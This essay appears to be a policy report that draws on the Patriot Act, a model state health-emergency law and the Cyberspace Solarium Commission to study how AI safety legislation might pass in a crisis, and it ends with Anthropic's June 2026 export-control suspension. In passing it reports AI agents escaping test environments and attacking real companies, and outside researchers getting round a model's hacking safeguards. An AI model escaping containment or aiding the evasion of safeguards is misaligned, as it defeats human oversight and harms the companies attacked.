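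Individual groups were more specific. Morton Halperin and Kate Martin testified before the House Judiciary Committee on September 24 for the Center for National Security Studies, which had worked on these questions for thirty years (Halperin and Martin 2001, *Testimony of Morton H. Halperin and Kate Martin*). Library associations listed the clauses that worried them, including wider access to business records. On October 2, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked Congress to deliberate carefully before making permanent changes to the law (Murphy 2001, *ACLU Says Safety and Freedom Compatible*). In the months after the attacks, the ACLU produced more than 200 documents for Congress and the press and helped people send 150,000 faxes and emails.

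The groups had experts, arguments and access to Congress, but they don't seem to have had a complete rival bill. The debate centered on the Justice Department's text, and critics spent the six weeks trying to remove or narrow its clauses.

### A sunset for some of the powers

The most important safeguard was the sunset clause, which came from members of Congress. In the Congressional Record (2011), Leahy recalls working with Dick Armey, the Republican House majority leader, to put expiry dates on certain surveillance powers. They had very different political philosophies but agreed that the bill needed expiry dates. Civil liberties groups had argued for caution, and their campaign may have made it easier for members to insist on the clause.

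The Patriot Act's sunset clause set sixteen provisions to expire at the end of 2005, including roving wiretaps in national security cases and broader access to business records. According to a list from the Center for Democracy and Technology, the clause did not cover searches that agents could carry out without immediately telling the owner, the relaxed rules for national security letters (demands for records that the FBI can issue without a judge), or the new definition of domestic terrorism. It also did not cover the extension to the internet of orders to record whom people contact. Congress had declined to pass that power in 2000, but made it permanent about six weeks after the September 11 attacks.

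CDT wanted Congress to use the deadline to add checks and balances, and did not want even most of the controversial provisions to expire entirely. For a while this worked. In 2005 the Senate unanimously approved a renewal bill that did much to correct the act's worst faults, according to the Center for American Progress' *Statement on Renewal of the PATRIOT Act*. Negotiators from the two chambers then removed the key changes, and a bipartisan group of senators blocked the resulting bill in December. Some of them still resented the haste of 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Life for Patriot Act Is No Bush Win*. On the day of the vote, the New York Times revealed that the White House had secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to eavesdrop without warrants in the United States. Senator Charles Schumer said the article greatly influenced his vote to block the bill,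 according to Time's *The President's Patriot Act Stumble*.

The resistance lasted only a few weeks. The Senate accepted a six-month extension, but House Judiciary Committee chairman James Sensenbrenner cut it to five weeks (Los Angeles Times' *Patriot Act Extension Is Cut From 6 Months to 5 Weeks*). The White House then offered a few concessions, such as letting people who received a demand for business records challenge the accompanying gag order before a judge, and no longer requiring recipients of national security letters to tell the FBI who their lawyer was. In March 2006 Congress made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent.

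Congress set a new expiry date for the roving wiretap and business records powers, and for a 2004 "lone wolf" provision that covered foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. The House had wanted ten years and offered seven, but the Senate held out for four, as one of its negotiators explains in the Congressional Record (2005). Each later deadline created pressure to renew. KUNC's *Rand Paul, Tea Party Ask What About Privacy* (2011) reports that the Obama administration pushed for renewal as hard as Bush's had, and that in 2011 it sent the director of national intelligence to warn that a lapse could slow the analysis of material from Osama bin Laden's compound. A critic interviewed for the piece replied that investigators could keep using an expired power in any case they had already opened. The House debated the 2011 renewal for about half an hour. A record 23 senators voted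 against it, but Senate leaders allowed no vote on Leahy's proposal for more oversight, according to the ACLU's *Four More Years Unchecked Spying Surveillance and Secrecy*.

The public could not judge that renewal properly because it didn't know how the government was using the law. Brookings' *Beyond Snowden* (2016) describes how the NSA used a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act to build a nationwide database of Americans' telephone records. The program relied on the business records provision, one of the few that still had an expiry date. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the program in 2013. When the provision next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress restored it only in a law that ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 Congress failed to agree on another extension, and the three provisions that still had expiry dates lapsed.

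The sunset clause therefore ended some of the powers, but only after more than eighteen years and a leak. Because of the deadline, supporters of bulk collection had to win a vote to continue it. Otherwise, opponents would have had to pass a new law against the wishes of anyone content with the old one. A sunset clause in an AI law would similarly work best alongside a duty to publish how officials interpret and use their powers.

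### A health law years in preparation

The anthrax letters killed five people. Doctors confirmed the first case on October 4, 2001. Days later, the general counsel of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked the Center for Law and the Public's Health at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities to draft a model law for the states. The center posted a first draft on October 23. *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (Gostin, 2002) gives the lead drafter's account.

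The drafters could work this fast because they already had much of the material. Aryanpur's *Law Professor Drafts Legislation with CDC* reports that Lawrence Gostin had worked on such legislation with an advisory committee for several years. Since 2000 a group of states and national organizations had been developing a broader model public health law, which they had contracted Gostin to write. In April 2001 experts in health, emergency management and national security had met at the Cantigny conference center near Chicago to discuss state emergency powers and bioterrorism. Two exercises, Dark Winter and TOPOFF, had simulated attacks with smallpox and plague and exposed serious weaknesses in the public health system. HHS (2001), the federal health department, described the act as the product of a process the CDC had led for the past six months, which fits the date of the April meeting.

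The drafters also borrowed language from existing state laws, partly because legislators would find it more credible. Colorado, for example, already legally defined bioterrorism and an "emergency epidemic." Hodge (2012), one of the drafters, says in *The Evolution of Law in Biopreparedness* that almost no other state had such a category before 2001.

The outside experts had ties to government. The CDC had helped found their center only months before the attacks, and organizations representing governors, state legislators and attorneys general collaborated on the text. Those organizations already had the contacts with state officials that contingency planners would otherwise have to build.

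### Quarantine, seizure and their limits

Legislatures in many states had written public health law one disease at a time, often before courts strengthened individual rights. As a result, a health officer might lack a necessary power against one disease and have almost unlimited power against another. The model act was meant to correct both problems.

Under the December version, a governor could declare a public health emergency only if the state faced an actual or imminent threat of illness from certain causes, such as bioterrorism or a new or previously controlled infectious agent. The threat also had to carry a high probability of many deaths, many serious disabilities, or widespread exposure to something likely to cause substantial future harm. The governor had to consult health experts first unless the delay would endanger the public. The declaration lapsed after 30 days unless the governor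 renewed it, and the legislature could end it at any time by majority vote.

A declaration let officials isolate infected people and quarantine those who might be infected. They had to use the least restrictive means, which could be confinement at home, and provide food, medicine and a way to communicate. Anyone they detained had a right to court review on a strict timetable, with an appointed lawyer. Officials could also take over property. If they used a private clinic to treat patients, the state had to compensate the owner, but it owed nothing for closing a business or destroying goods that endangered health. Gostin argues that compensation in those cases would discourage officials from acting. Officials acting under the law were immune from liability unless they were grossly negligent or committed willful misconduct.

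An AI law would need the same distinction between using property and making it safe. A government that took over a lab's computing cluster for its own research would presumably owe the company money. If the government shut the cluster down because a model there was out of control, the company's claim to compensation would be much weaker.

### Objections and the second draft

People downloaded the first draft tens of thousands of times, and the center received hundreds of comments. Many objections concerned the governor's power. The ACLU's *Q&A On the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* accepted that states needed new legislation but objected that the model included too few checks, defined an emergency broadly enough to include HIV, and did not properly protect the privacy of medical records that doctors would have to disclose. It noted that officials had used quarantine against particular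 racial and national groups in the past. The gay rights organization Human Rights Campaign also raised concerns. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of conservative state legislators, opposed the draft, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* reports that gun activists were among the draft's most influential opponents. Food, transport, drug and health care companies lobbied against having to share data and give up property.

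Some critics doubted that states needed the model health law. The law professor Jonathan Turley argued that governors could already quarantine areas and control travel, and that the country lacked staff and money for public health. Turley (2002) wrote that "one-man rule" had made government neither more efficient nor more effective. George Annas, a health law scholar at Boston University, thought that bioterrorism was inherently a federal matter and that the model law belonged in the nineteenth century.

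The center published a second draft on December 21, with three main changes:

- The definition of an emergency now covered only bioterrorism and new or previously controlled diseases, which in Gostin's view virtually excluded HIV and ordinary influenza.
- The legislature could end an emergency immediately by a simple majority. In the first draft it had to wait 60 days and find a two-thirds majority.
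- People who refused vaccination or treatment no longer faced criminal penalties, though officials could isolate or quarantine them if necessary.

Hodge adds that the drafters strengthened the procedural rights of people in quarantine. The Heritage Foundation criticized some revisions for changing only the wording, so that officials were now "protecting" people instead of "controlling" them. But the change to the legislature's power was substantive, because under the first draft a governor with the support of a third of either chamber could probably have kept an emergency going indefinitely.

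Gostin's reply to the remaining critics is strongest when he compares the model act with existing law, since states could already quarantine people and seize property, often with fewer protections. His complaint that critics rarely identified standards the drafters could strengthen is less convincing, because the second draft changed several standards in response to critics. He also says the act did not allow officials to vaccinate or treat anyone by force, but a person who must choose between a vaccine and confinement is still under considerable compulsion.

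He also says the center agreed to write the law only because frightened governments acting on their own might have passed something more draconian. This is close to the reasoning of AI contingency planners.

### What counts as adoption

Within a year of the second draft, legislators had introduced bills based on the model in 36 states and the District of Columbia. Gostin lists 20 states, plus the District, that by October 2002 had enacted a version or were expected to do so shortly. According to testimony later published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 39 states had introduced bills and 22 had passed laws that used the model "in whole or part." The center found that 39 legislatures had passed related bills by 2006. In 2011 the Network for Public Health Law applied a narrower test, counting only places where the law had a category called a public health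 emergency or something similar, and found 26 states and the District.

Any of these numbers would be a success for a text written in under three weeks, but they don't measure how many states adopted the safeguards. HHS had told states they could take and adapt any part of the model, which Hodge calls a menu. A legislature could copy the quarantine power, leave out the appointed lawyer and still be counted. Some states would also have passed new emergency laws after the anthrax letters without a model.

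Flexibility was probably necessary to interest so many states. *Standardizing States of Emergency* (2021) draws on archives and interviews with 34 experts who helped develop four model health laws between 1999 and 2007. It found that drafters had to satisfy audiences with competing demands, and that they presented their texts as objective, representative and flexible to win political acceptance, with varying success. AI safety advocates would have the same problem. Letting states adopt only parts of a model law would attract more sponsors, but states might then drop the clauses the advocates care about most.

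### The pandemic and the governors

COVID-19 was the largest test of these laws. Gostin reassessed them with the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello in *Public Health Law Modernization 2.0* (Mello and Gostin, 2023). They conclude that laws designed mainly for bioterrorism worked poorly in a pandemic that lasted for years. The powers were too narrow in some respects, because they did not clearly authorize measures that officials needed, but also too broad, because the checks on governors fell short of what the public expected. Mello and Gostin recommend meaningful legislative checks and stronger standards for executive orders, which concedes part of the critics' case from 2001. But they also think many states have since cut emergency powers dangerously far.

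The model act's weakness seems to be that a governor could prolong an emergency by renewing the declaration every 30 days, unless a majority of legislators voted to end it. That is reasonable for a smallpox attack lasting six weeks, but over two years it leaves the legislature mostly uninvolved. Under Pacific Legal Foundation's *Emergency Power Limitation Act* (2020), a rival model law, statewide emergency orders that infringe constitutional rights would instead expire after a short period unless the legislature ratified them.

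Most state courts continued to read public health powers broadly, but the supreme courts of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin held that health orders exceeded the authority legislatures had delegated, according to *Reclaiming Public Health Authority*. Wisconsin had been on Gostin's 2002 list, so adopting some version of the model did not guarantee that later orders would survive in court. New York had considered a bill but was not on the list. Its legislature gave the governor broad emergency powers when the pandemic came, and *Protecting the Public's Health in Pandemics* suggests that a clear statute drawing on the model act might have avoided this.

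Drafters still have not settled the dispute. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes model laws for states, approved a new act that lets a governor keep renewing an emergency without the legislature's approval. Diller (2024), in *Governors Slightly More Bound?*, calls the act disappointing on the whole. Gatter, a law professor at Saint Louis University, draws a lesson from the backlash that applies to any emergency power: people frustrated by particular orders try to take away officials' authority to issue orders at all.

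### Why some safeguards lasted

The Patriot Act included a sunset clause because Leahy and Armey insisted on it, and in 2005 senators protected what was left of it by refusing the House's longer terms. Prior drafting probably mattered little. A sunset clause needs only a date and a list of sections, so legislators can write one in an afternoon, and the hard part is winning the argument over which sections to include. A right to a hearing within a fixed time, with a lawyer and a defined standard of proof, is much harder to improvise. The model act had such rights from the start because its drafters had spent years working with the relevant case law.

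Public criticism improved the model act, most clearly in the legislature's power to end an emergency. Finding out how many state laws included that improvement would require reading each one. Criticism of the Patriot Act was just as public and came from a larger coalition, but it changed less, probably because the administration controlled the text and had a deadline in its favor. Criticism seems to have had more effect on drafters who wanted many legislatures to adopt their work.

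A legislature can amend a model law without its drafters' consent, but the drafting can make safeguards harder to remove. If an AI bill puts the power to halt a training run in one section and the company's right to a hearing in another, a hurried committee can drop the second section without touching the first. Under the sample clause on halting training runs, the order stays in force only if the hearing is held, so the committee would have to rewrite the power itself to remove the hearing.

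## Ties to officials: the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and AI policy groups

A federal agency asked for the model health law of 2001, so its drafters knew that somebody in government would read it. Nobody has asked most AI safety groups for a draft, so someone has to bring their text to the right official and vouch for it, which is hard to arrange during an emergency. An official who receives dozens of proposals in a day has no time to check who wrote them and will probably start by calling people whose advice has been good before, which gives those people a large say in which drafts the official reads.

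AI safety advocates cite several cases, including the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to work out how the United States should defend itself against cyberattacks. Some of its members sat in Congress and could introduce its draft bills themselves.

### A commission with seats in Congress

The commission's mandate came from a section of the annual defense authorization act, which members of Congress treat as certain to pass. The section called for "a consensus on a strategic approach" to defending the country against serious cyberattacks, according to Nextgov's *Defense bill requires cyber warfare doctrine* (2018). Four of the fourteen members were sitting legislators, four came from the executive branch and six were outside experts. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, led the commission. King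 sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the defense bill. The commission's executive director, Mark Montgomery, had been that committee's policy director.

King told an August 2020 hearing that the commission aimed to be "the 9/11 Commission, without 9/11." According to the hearing record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Findings and Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2024), the members met 30 times and staff held more than 400 consultations with companies, governments and researchers. The commission published a report with 82 recommendations in March 2020, then turned more than 50 of them into draft bill text. Senator Joe Manchin, the senior Democrat at the hearing, called this decision immensely important because writing bill language forces people to think an idea through. Without the drafts, he said, much of the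 work might be "collecting dust on someone's shelf." His colleagues had still changed the proposals, sometimes significantly.

The legislators on the commission then filed much of the text as amendments to the next defense bill. King sponsored or co-sponsored 18 amendments, and Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, was involved in at least 16, according to FCW (2020). An outside group would have had to find a member of Congress to sponsor each one.

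The commission's access mattered most for its best-known proposal, a national cyber director in the White House to coordinate the agencies. The Trump administration opposed the idea, and the two senators running the hearing had thought it needed more work. King and Gallagher spent a couple of months revising it. In July 2020 the House bill included the post, while the Senate bill only ordered a study. The final act created it, and Chris Inglis, a commissioner, became the first director in 2021.

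Much of the rest was weaker. WisPolitics reproduces a list of 26 items in the final act that came from the commission's work, and 11 of them require a report, review or assessment. For example, the commission had wanted to require defense contractors to join a program for sharing threat intelligence, but the act required the Pentagon to assess whether such a program was feasible.

### Before and after SolarWinds

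Congress approved the final defense bill in December 2020, by majorities large enough to override the veto that followed. Days later, security researchers revealed that hackers had broken into several federal agencies by hiding malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software. The commission therefore achieved its biggest legislative success without the help of a crisis, by relying on a bill that had to pass every year and on members who could amend it.

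The law on reporting cyberattacks is a better test of what preparation does in a crisis. The commission had recommended that Congress require companies running critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, to report serious incidents. The SolarWinds hack and a May 2021 ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply line for the East Coast, strengthened the case. Both raised concern that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of attacks, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

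Even then, the law was slow to pass. The House approved a reporting requirement in September 2021 as part of its defense bill, but the version it passed in December left the requirement out, Alston & Bird reported. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers, Industry Stunned Incident Reporting Cut From NDAA* describes a dispute over how the Senate should handle amendments, which had stalled the whole bill. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and lawmakers feared the conflict would lead to attacks on American infrastructure. President Biden signed the reporting law on March 15, 2022, as part of a large spending act (Mayer Brown's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act Signed Into US Law* (2022)).

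The law came fifteen months after SolarWinds. The commission had helped put the idea on the agenda, but the leaders of the House and Senate homeland security committees got it passed. Montgomery told Inside Cybersecurity that the wording was "very very close to the Senate version," and a banking group quoted in the same article credited the committee leaders.

The law still doesn't require any company to report an attack. It left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final one. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report. Many comments on the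 proposal asked for a narrower scope and less burden, so companies had a second chance to influence the law after Congress had voted. An AI law that leaves its main definitions to an agency would have the same problem, and its supporters would need contacts in that agency for years after the emergency.

### What the 80 percent figure counts

Advocates often say that the government carried out about 80 percent of the commission's recommendations. The figure comes from the *2024 Annual Report on Implementation*, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published for the commission's successor body. According to the report, about 80 percent "have been fully implemented or are nearing implementation." Other accounts soon used looser wording. A subheading in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cyberspace Solarium Commission Outlines Ten New Cyber Policy Priorities* describes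 80 percent as implemented, while Wiley Rein's *After the Cyberspace Solarium Commission’s Successful Run, What’s Left to Do?* also counts recommendations that were on track.

The yearly scores in Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, show how much the definition matters:

| Year | Fully implemented | Nearing implementation | On track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22% | 13% | 44% |
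| 2022 | 30% | 28% | 27% |
| 2023 | 40% | 28% | 22% |
| 2024 | 48% | 32% | 12% |
| 2025 | 35% | 34% | 17% |

Even in the best year, the government had fully implemented fewer than half of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's recommendations. In 2025 the number fell from 39 to 29, largely because of staff and budget cuts.

The definition of "implemented" is also generous. A recommendation counts once Congress has passed it, the president has issued an executive order, or someone has taken "other definitive action." Ma and Montgomery therefore list the incident-reporting law as fully implemented, although no company has to report anything yet. A recommendation can count as "nearing" if it is in a bill with a clear path to approval. Montgomery also used to run the program he is assessing, but he and Ma reported the 2025 reversal prominently and moved recommendations down when an office lost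 its staff.

Thirty-five percent is still a good result for a commission, and some of the 29 recommendations are substantial, such as creating a national cyber director. But the commission's 80 percent figure is the wrong one for an AI safety group to use when estimating how much of its draft will become law. The report's lowest category, which contained two recommendations in 2025, may be more useful to such a group. It covers recommendations that are not advancing for now but are "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action."

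### Sherman's case for positioning

In June 2026 Gabriel Sherman, writing as gabsherm, applied cases like this to AI in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*. Sherman argues that AI safety groups already have good proposals but lack the position to get them adopted. In a crisis, according to Sherman, the content of legislation depends almost entirely on proposals and relationships that already exist and on people whom officials already trust. AI makes this more urgent because the technology may change so quickly that advocates get only a few policy windows, with little time to regroup after losing one.

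Sherman suggests that advocates build long-term relationships with legislative staff, who do much of the drafting and whom members tend to consult before outside experts. Advocates should also know committee chairs and agency officials well enough to be among the first people they call. Their proposals should be technically sound and short enough to serve as the starting point for a negotiation. Sherman also suggests circulating their definition of the problem early, so that officials don't first hear about an AI disaster from the industry.

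The post's three historical examples are the bank rescue of 2008, the incident-reporting law and the Patriot Act. It gets some details wrong. The Treasury wrote its three-page bank bill after Lehman Brothers failed, not months before the crisis, and the incident-reporting law carried out one of the commission's recommendations, not a large share of them. A more serious problem, which Sherman admits, is that the law that passed in each example came from relationships inside the government. The examples show that insiders with a plan do well, which is weak evidence that outsiders would.

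University lawyers wrote the model health law, so it is a better precedent for outsiders, but they too had worked with government agencies for years. An AI safety group might get a similar result if officials commissioned a draft from it, or if a former colleague joined the committee that would write the law.

The advice to keep proposals short also has limits, because staff in a hurry would probably want both a one-page explanation and a full draft of the bill. Treasury officials came to regret how short their 2008 bill was, while the Solarium Commission gave committees complete bill text on dozens of subjects.

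### The ties AI safety groups have built

Several groups already have some of the access Sherman describes. The post says the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Future of Life Institute, RAND and others have produced congressional testimony and draft legislative frameworks. Briefings let a group meet officials while a problem is in the news. In August 2026, after several developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments, the Institute for Law & AI held a two-hour event on the failures with another Washington think tank. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, gave the keynote, according to the institute. His staff now know whom to ask there, though the event does not show that he would call the institute in an emergency.

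Evaluation agreements create a different kind of tie. In 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. It had hired Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to lead its safety work. People who test models together learn who to contact about a bad result, and the government gets its own evidence. In an emergency, that evidence could matter more than a draft law, because officials would first want to know whether the danger was real.

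Fellowships create the closest ties because they put people inside officials' offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, trains people who know about AI or other new technologies and helps place them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow in a senator's office can explain a proposal to the senator directly and tell when colleagues are ready to hear it. Some fellows stay in government afterward.

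The AI industry has far more people doing similar work. Sherman counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending. The lobbyist count probably includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI for any client, so not all of them work for the labs or oppose safety rules. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* describes political funding "on both sides", safety advocates as well as industry, as ramping up before the 2026 midterm elections.

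Some people in the field want much more direct contact with policymakers. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 model briefly got policymakers' attention but that they still worry about the wrong risks. The author runs a think tank that does this kind of outreach and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

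### Fellowships and the charge of hidden influence

Critics see the same network as a way for a few rich donors to influence policy without the public noticing. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Some worked in congressional offices involved in AI legislation. Critics said the network was steering Washington toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased algorithms. They also suspected that the licensing rules some of its members favored would protect the leading AI companies from competition, and Open Philanthropy had given one of those companies, OpenAI, $30 million in 2017.

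The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, replied that it had not played an active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan, and fellows answer to the office where they work. Supporters say that Congress has few technical experts and that outside organizations have paid for science fellows there for decades.

These replies answer the charge of direct control better than the charge of concentration. A funder doesn't have to instruct anyone if it supports programs that attract people who already share its concerns. Suppose an official receives a draft from one group, asks a fellow about it and then checks with a think tank. If the same foundation supports all three, the official may think that three independent sources agree. Most of the funding was publicly disclosed, but an official in a hurry would not look it up,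 and disclosure rules for lobbyists generally do not cover advice from a fellow inside the office. Groups could reduce the problem by naming their funders on the draft and finding supporters who have other funders.

The comparison with industry lobbying is partly fair, but a congressional staff member's outside funding is usually harder to see than a lobbyist's client. Part of the critics' argument about priorities has weakened, because by 2026 AI agents were breaking out of test environments and attacking real companies, which made loss of control seem much less speculative. This does not address the objection that a small group of donors should not have so much say over which risks officials hear about.

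### When the contacts leave

Contacts with officials are also easy to lose. When Congress renewed the Solarium Commission in the 2021 defense act, it removed the commissioners from the Pentagon, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Of the commission's four legislators, only King was still in Congress by mid-2024.

After the change of administration in 2025, CISA lost nearly a third of its workforce, including staff who exchanged information with companies. The new administration also abolished the council that had given companies legal cover for sensitive discussions with the government, and many companies pulled back because they feared their data could become public. Ma and Montgomery conclude that these changes undermined trust built over nearly two decades.

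AI safety groups had the same experience. The new administration revoked the order that required agencies to evaluate AI risks, and gave the AI Safety Institute a new name and a narrower mission. According to Sherman, a federal AI advisory committee went dormant. A board that reviewed major cyberattacks was in the middle of an investigation when the government dissolved it. A runbook that listed the AI Safety Institute's leadership as the people to call would have been out of date within months.

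Offices can recover from staff losses. In September 2026, CISA was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies, according to Geller (2026). But the new staff will not know the people their predecessors trusted, so advocates will have to introduce themselves again.

Official interest in AI safety also rises and falls. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank, contrasts Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit with the 2025 Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone recommends preparing blueprints for the next rise in interest while working on proposals that also serve governments' current goals. One is crisis preparedness, since any government would have to deal with an AI-assisted attack on its power grid. Helping officials plan for such an attack would give safety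 groups a reason to stay in touch with an administration that has little interest in their other ideas.

Career officials and committee staff often outlast political appointees, so contacts with them tend to last longer, and a group that knows staff in both parties is less likely to lose access after an election. An office created by statute is also harder to abolish than one created by executive order. The national cyber director's office survived the transition from Biden to Trump, but the Senate did not confirm a new director until August 2025, so the office would have had no confirmed head in an emergency during the new administration's first six months.

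## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company switched off its two newest models worldwide. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after private talks. This was the nearest thing so far to sudden state control of a frontier lab's product, but the government took over only the decision of who could use the models. Anthropic kept its owners, staff and computers throughout. Congress, where AI safety groups had made many of their contacts by 2026, was not involved.

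### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration and Anthropic had been fighting since the winter over the company's refusal to let the armed forces use Claude, its family of models, for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept a contract term allowing all lawful uses. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude anyway. It was odd to threaten both, since the first implied that Claude was too risky for the armed forces to use and the second that they couldn't do without it.

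Anthropic refused. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The Pentagon does not appear to have carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

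### Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Officials were unprepared. According to AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*, Trump economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that models, like new drugs, should have to be proved safe before release, and the White House chief of staff disowned the idea that evening.

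On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers could also work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered model and that the voluntary design leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part.

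Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new AI models. The clause covers only that section, though companies might have read it as a promise that the government would not require licenses. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already had under other laws. Ten days later, seven weeks before the voluntary framework's deadline, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a license.

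### From the letter to the settlement

Anthropic released two models on Tuesday, June 9. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave a small number of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

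Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to impose an export license requirement on one company without a public rule. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

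Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Both accounts could be true if the request was informal and the evidence thin.

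The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Sacks compared it to making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, some of them its own, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published nothing to rebut it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. Anthropic maintains that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This doesn't prove the order was baseless, since strong safeguards can still be bypassed,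 but it makes the government's failure to publish evidence harder to excuse.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, Freifeld reported for Reuters. On the first Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. By the following Thursday, Anthropic's executives had sent Lutnick their own proposal for closer cooperation, GMT8 Press (2026) reported. Lutnick had addressed his first letter to Amodei, whom several officials had publicly attacked. His next letter, on June 26, went to the company's chief compute officer, according to Fortune (2026).

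That second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from its license requirement, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic changed the product and made promises about future ones. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made four commitments:

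- It will give government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before broad release.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant ways around its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
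- It will work with the government and other companies toward a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard.

Lutnick's letter stated the terms more briefly. Frenkel and Swanson report in the New York Times that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Almost anything could count as a change of circumstances.

AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* says the department strong-armed Anthropic into changing its safety protocols. Anthropic presents its commitments as a mix of nearly two years of earlier cooperation and its own new proposals. Both accounts have some merit, because the company already shared models for testing but made the new offers while its best products were offline. By September Lutnick was saying, "They've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

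### What a president can order at short notice

The Commerce Department can impose export controls quickly through an "is informed" letter because it doesn't have to publish a rule, invite comments or get formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. It had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, this letter's breadth was unprecedented.

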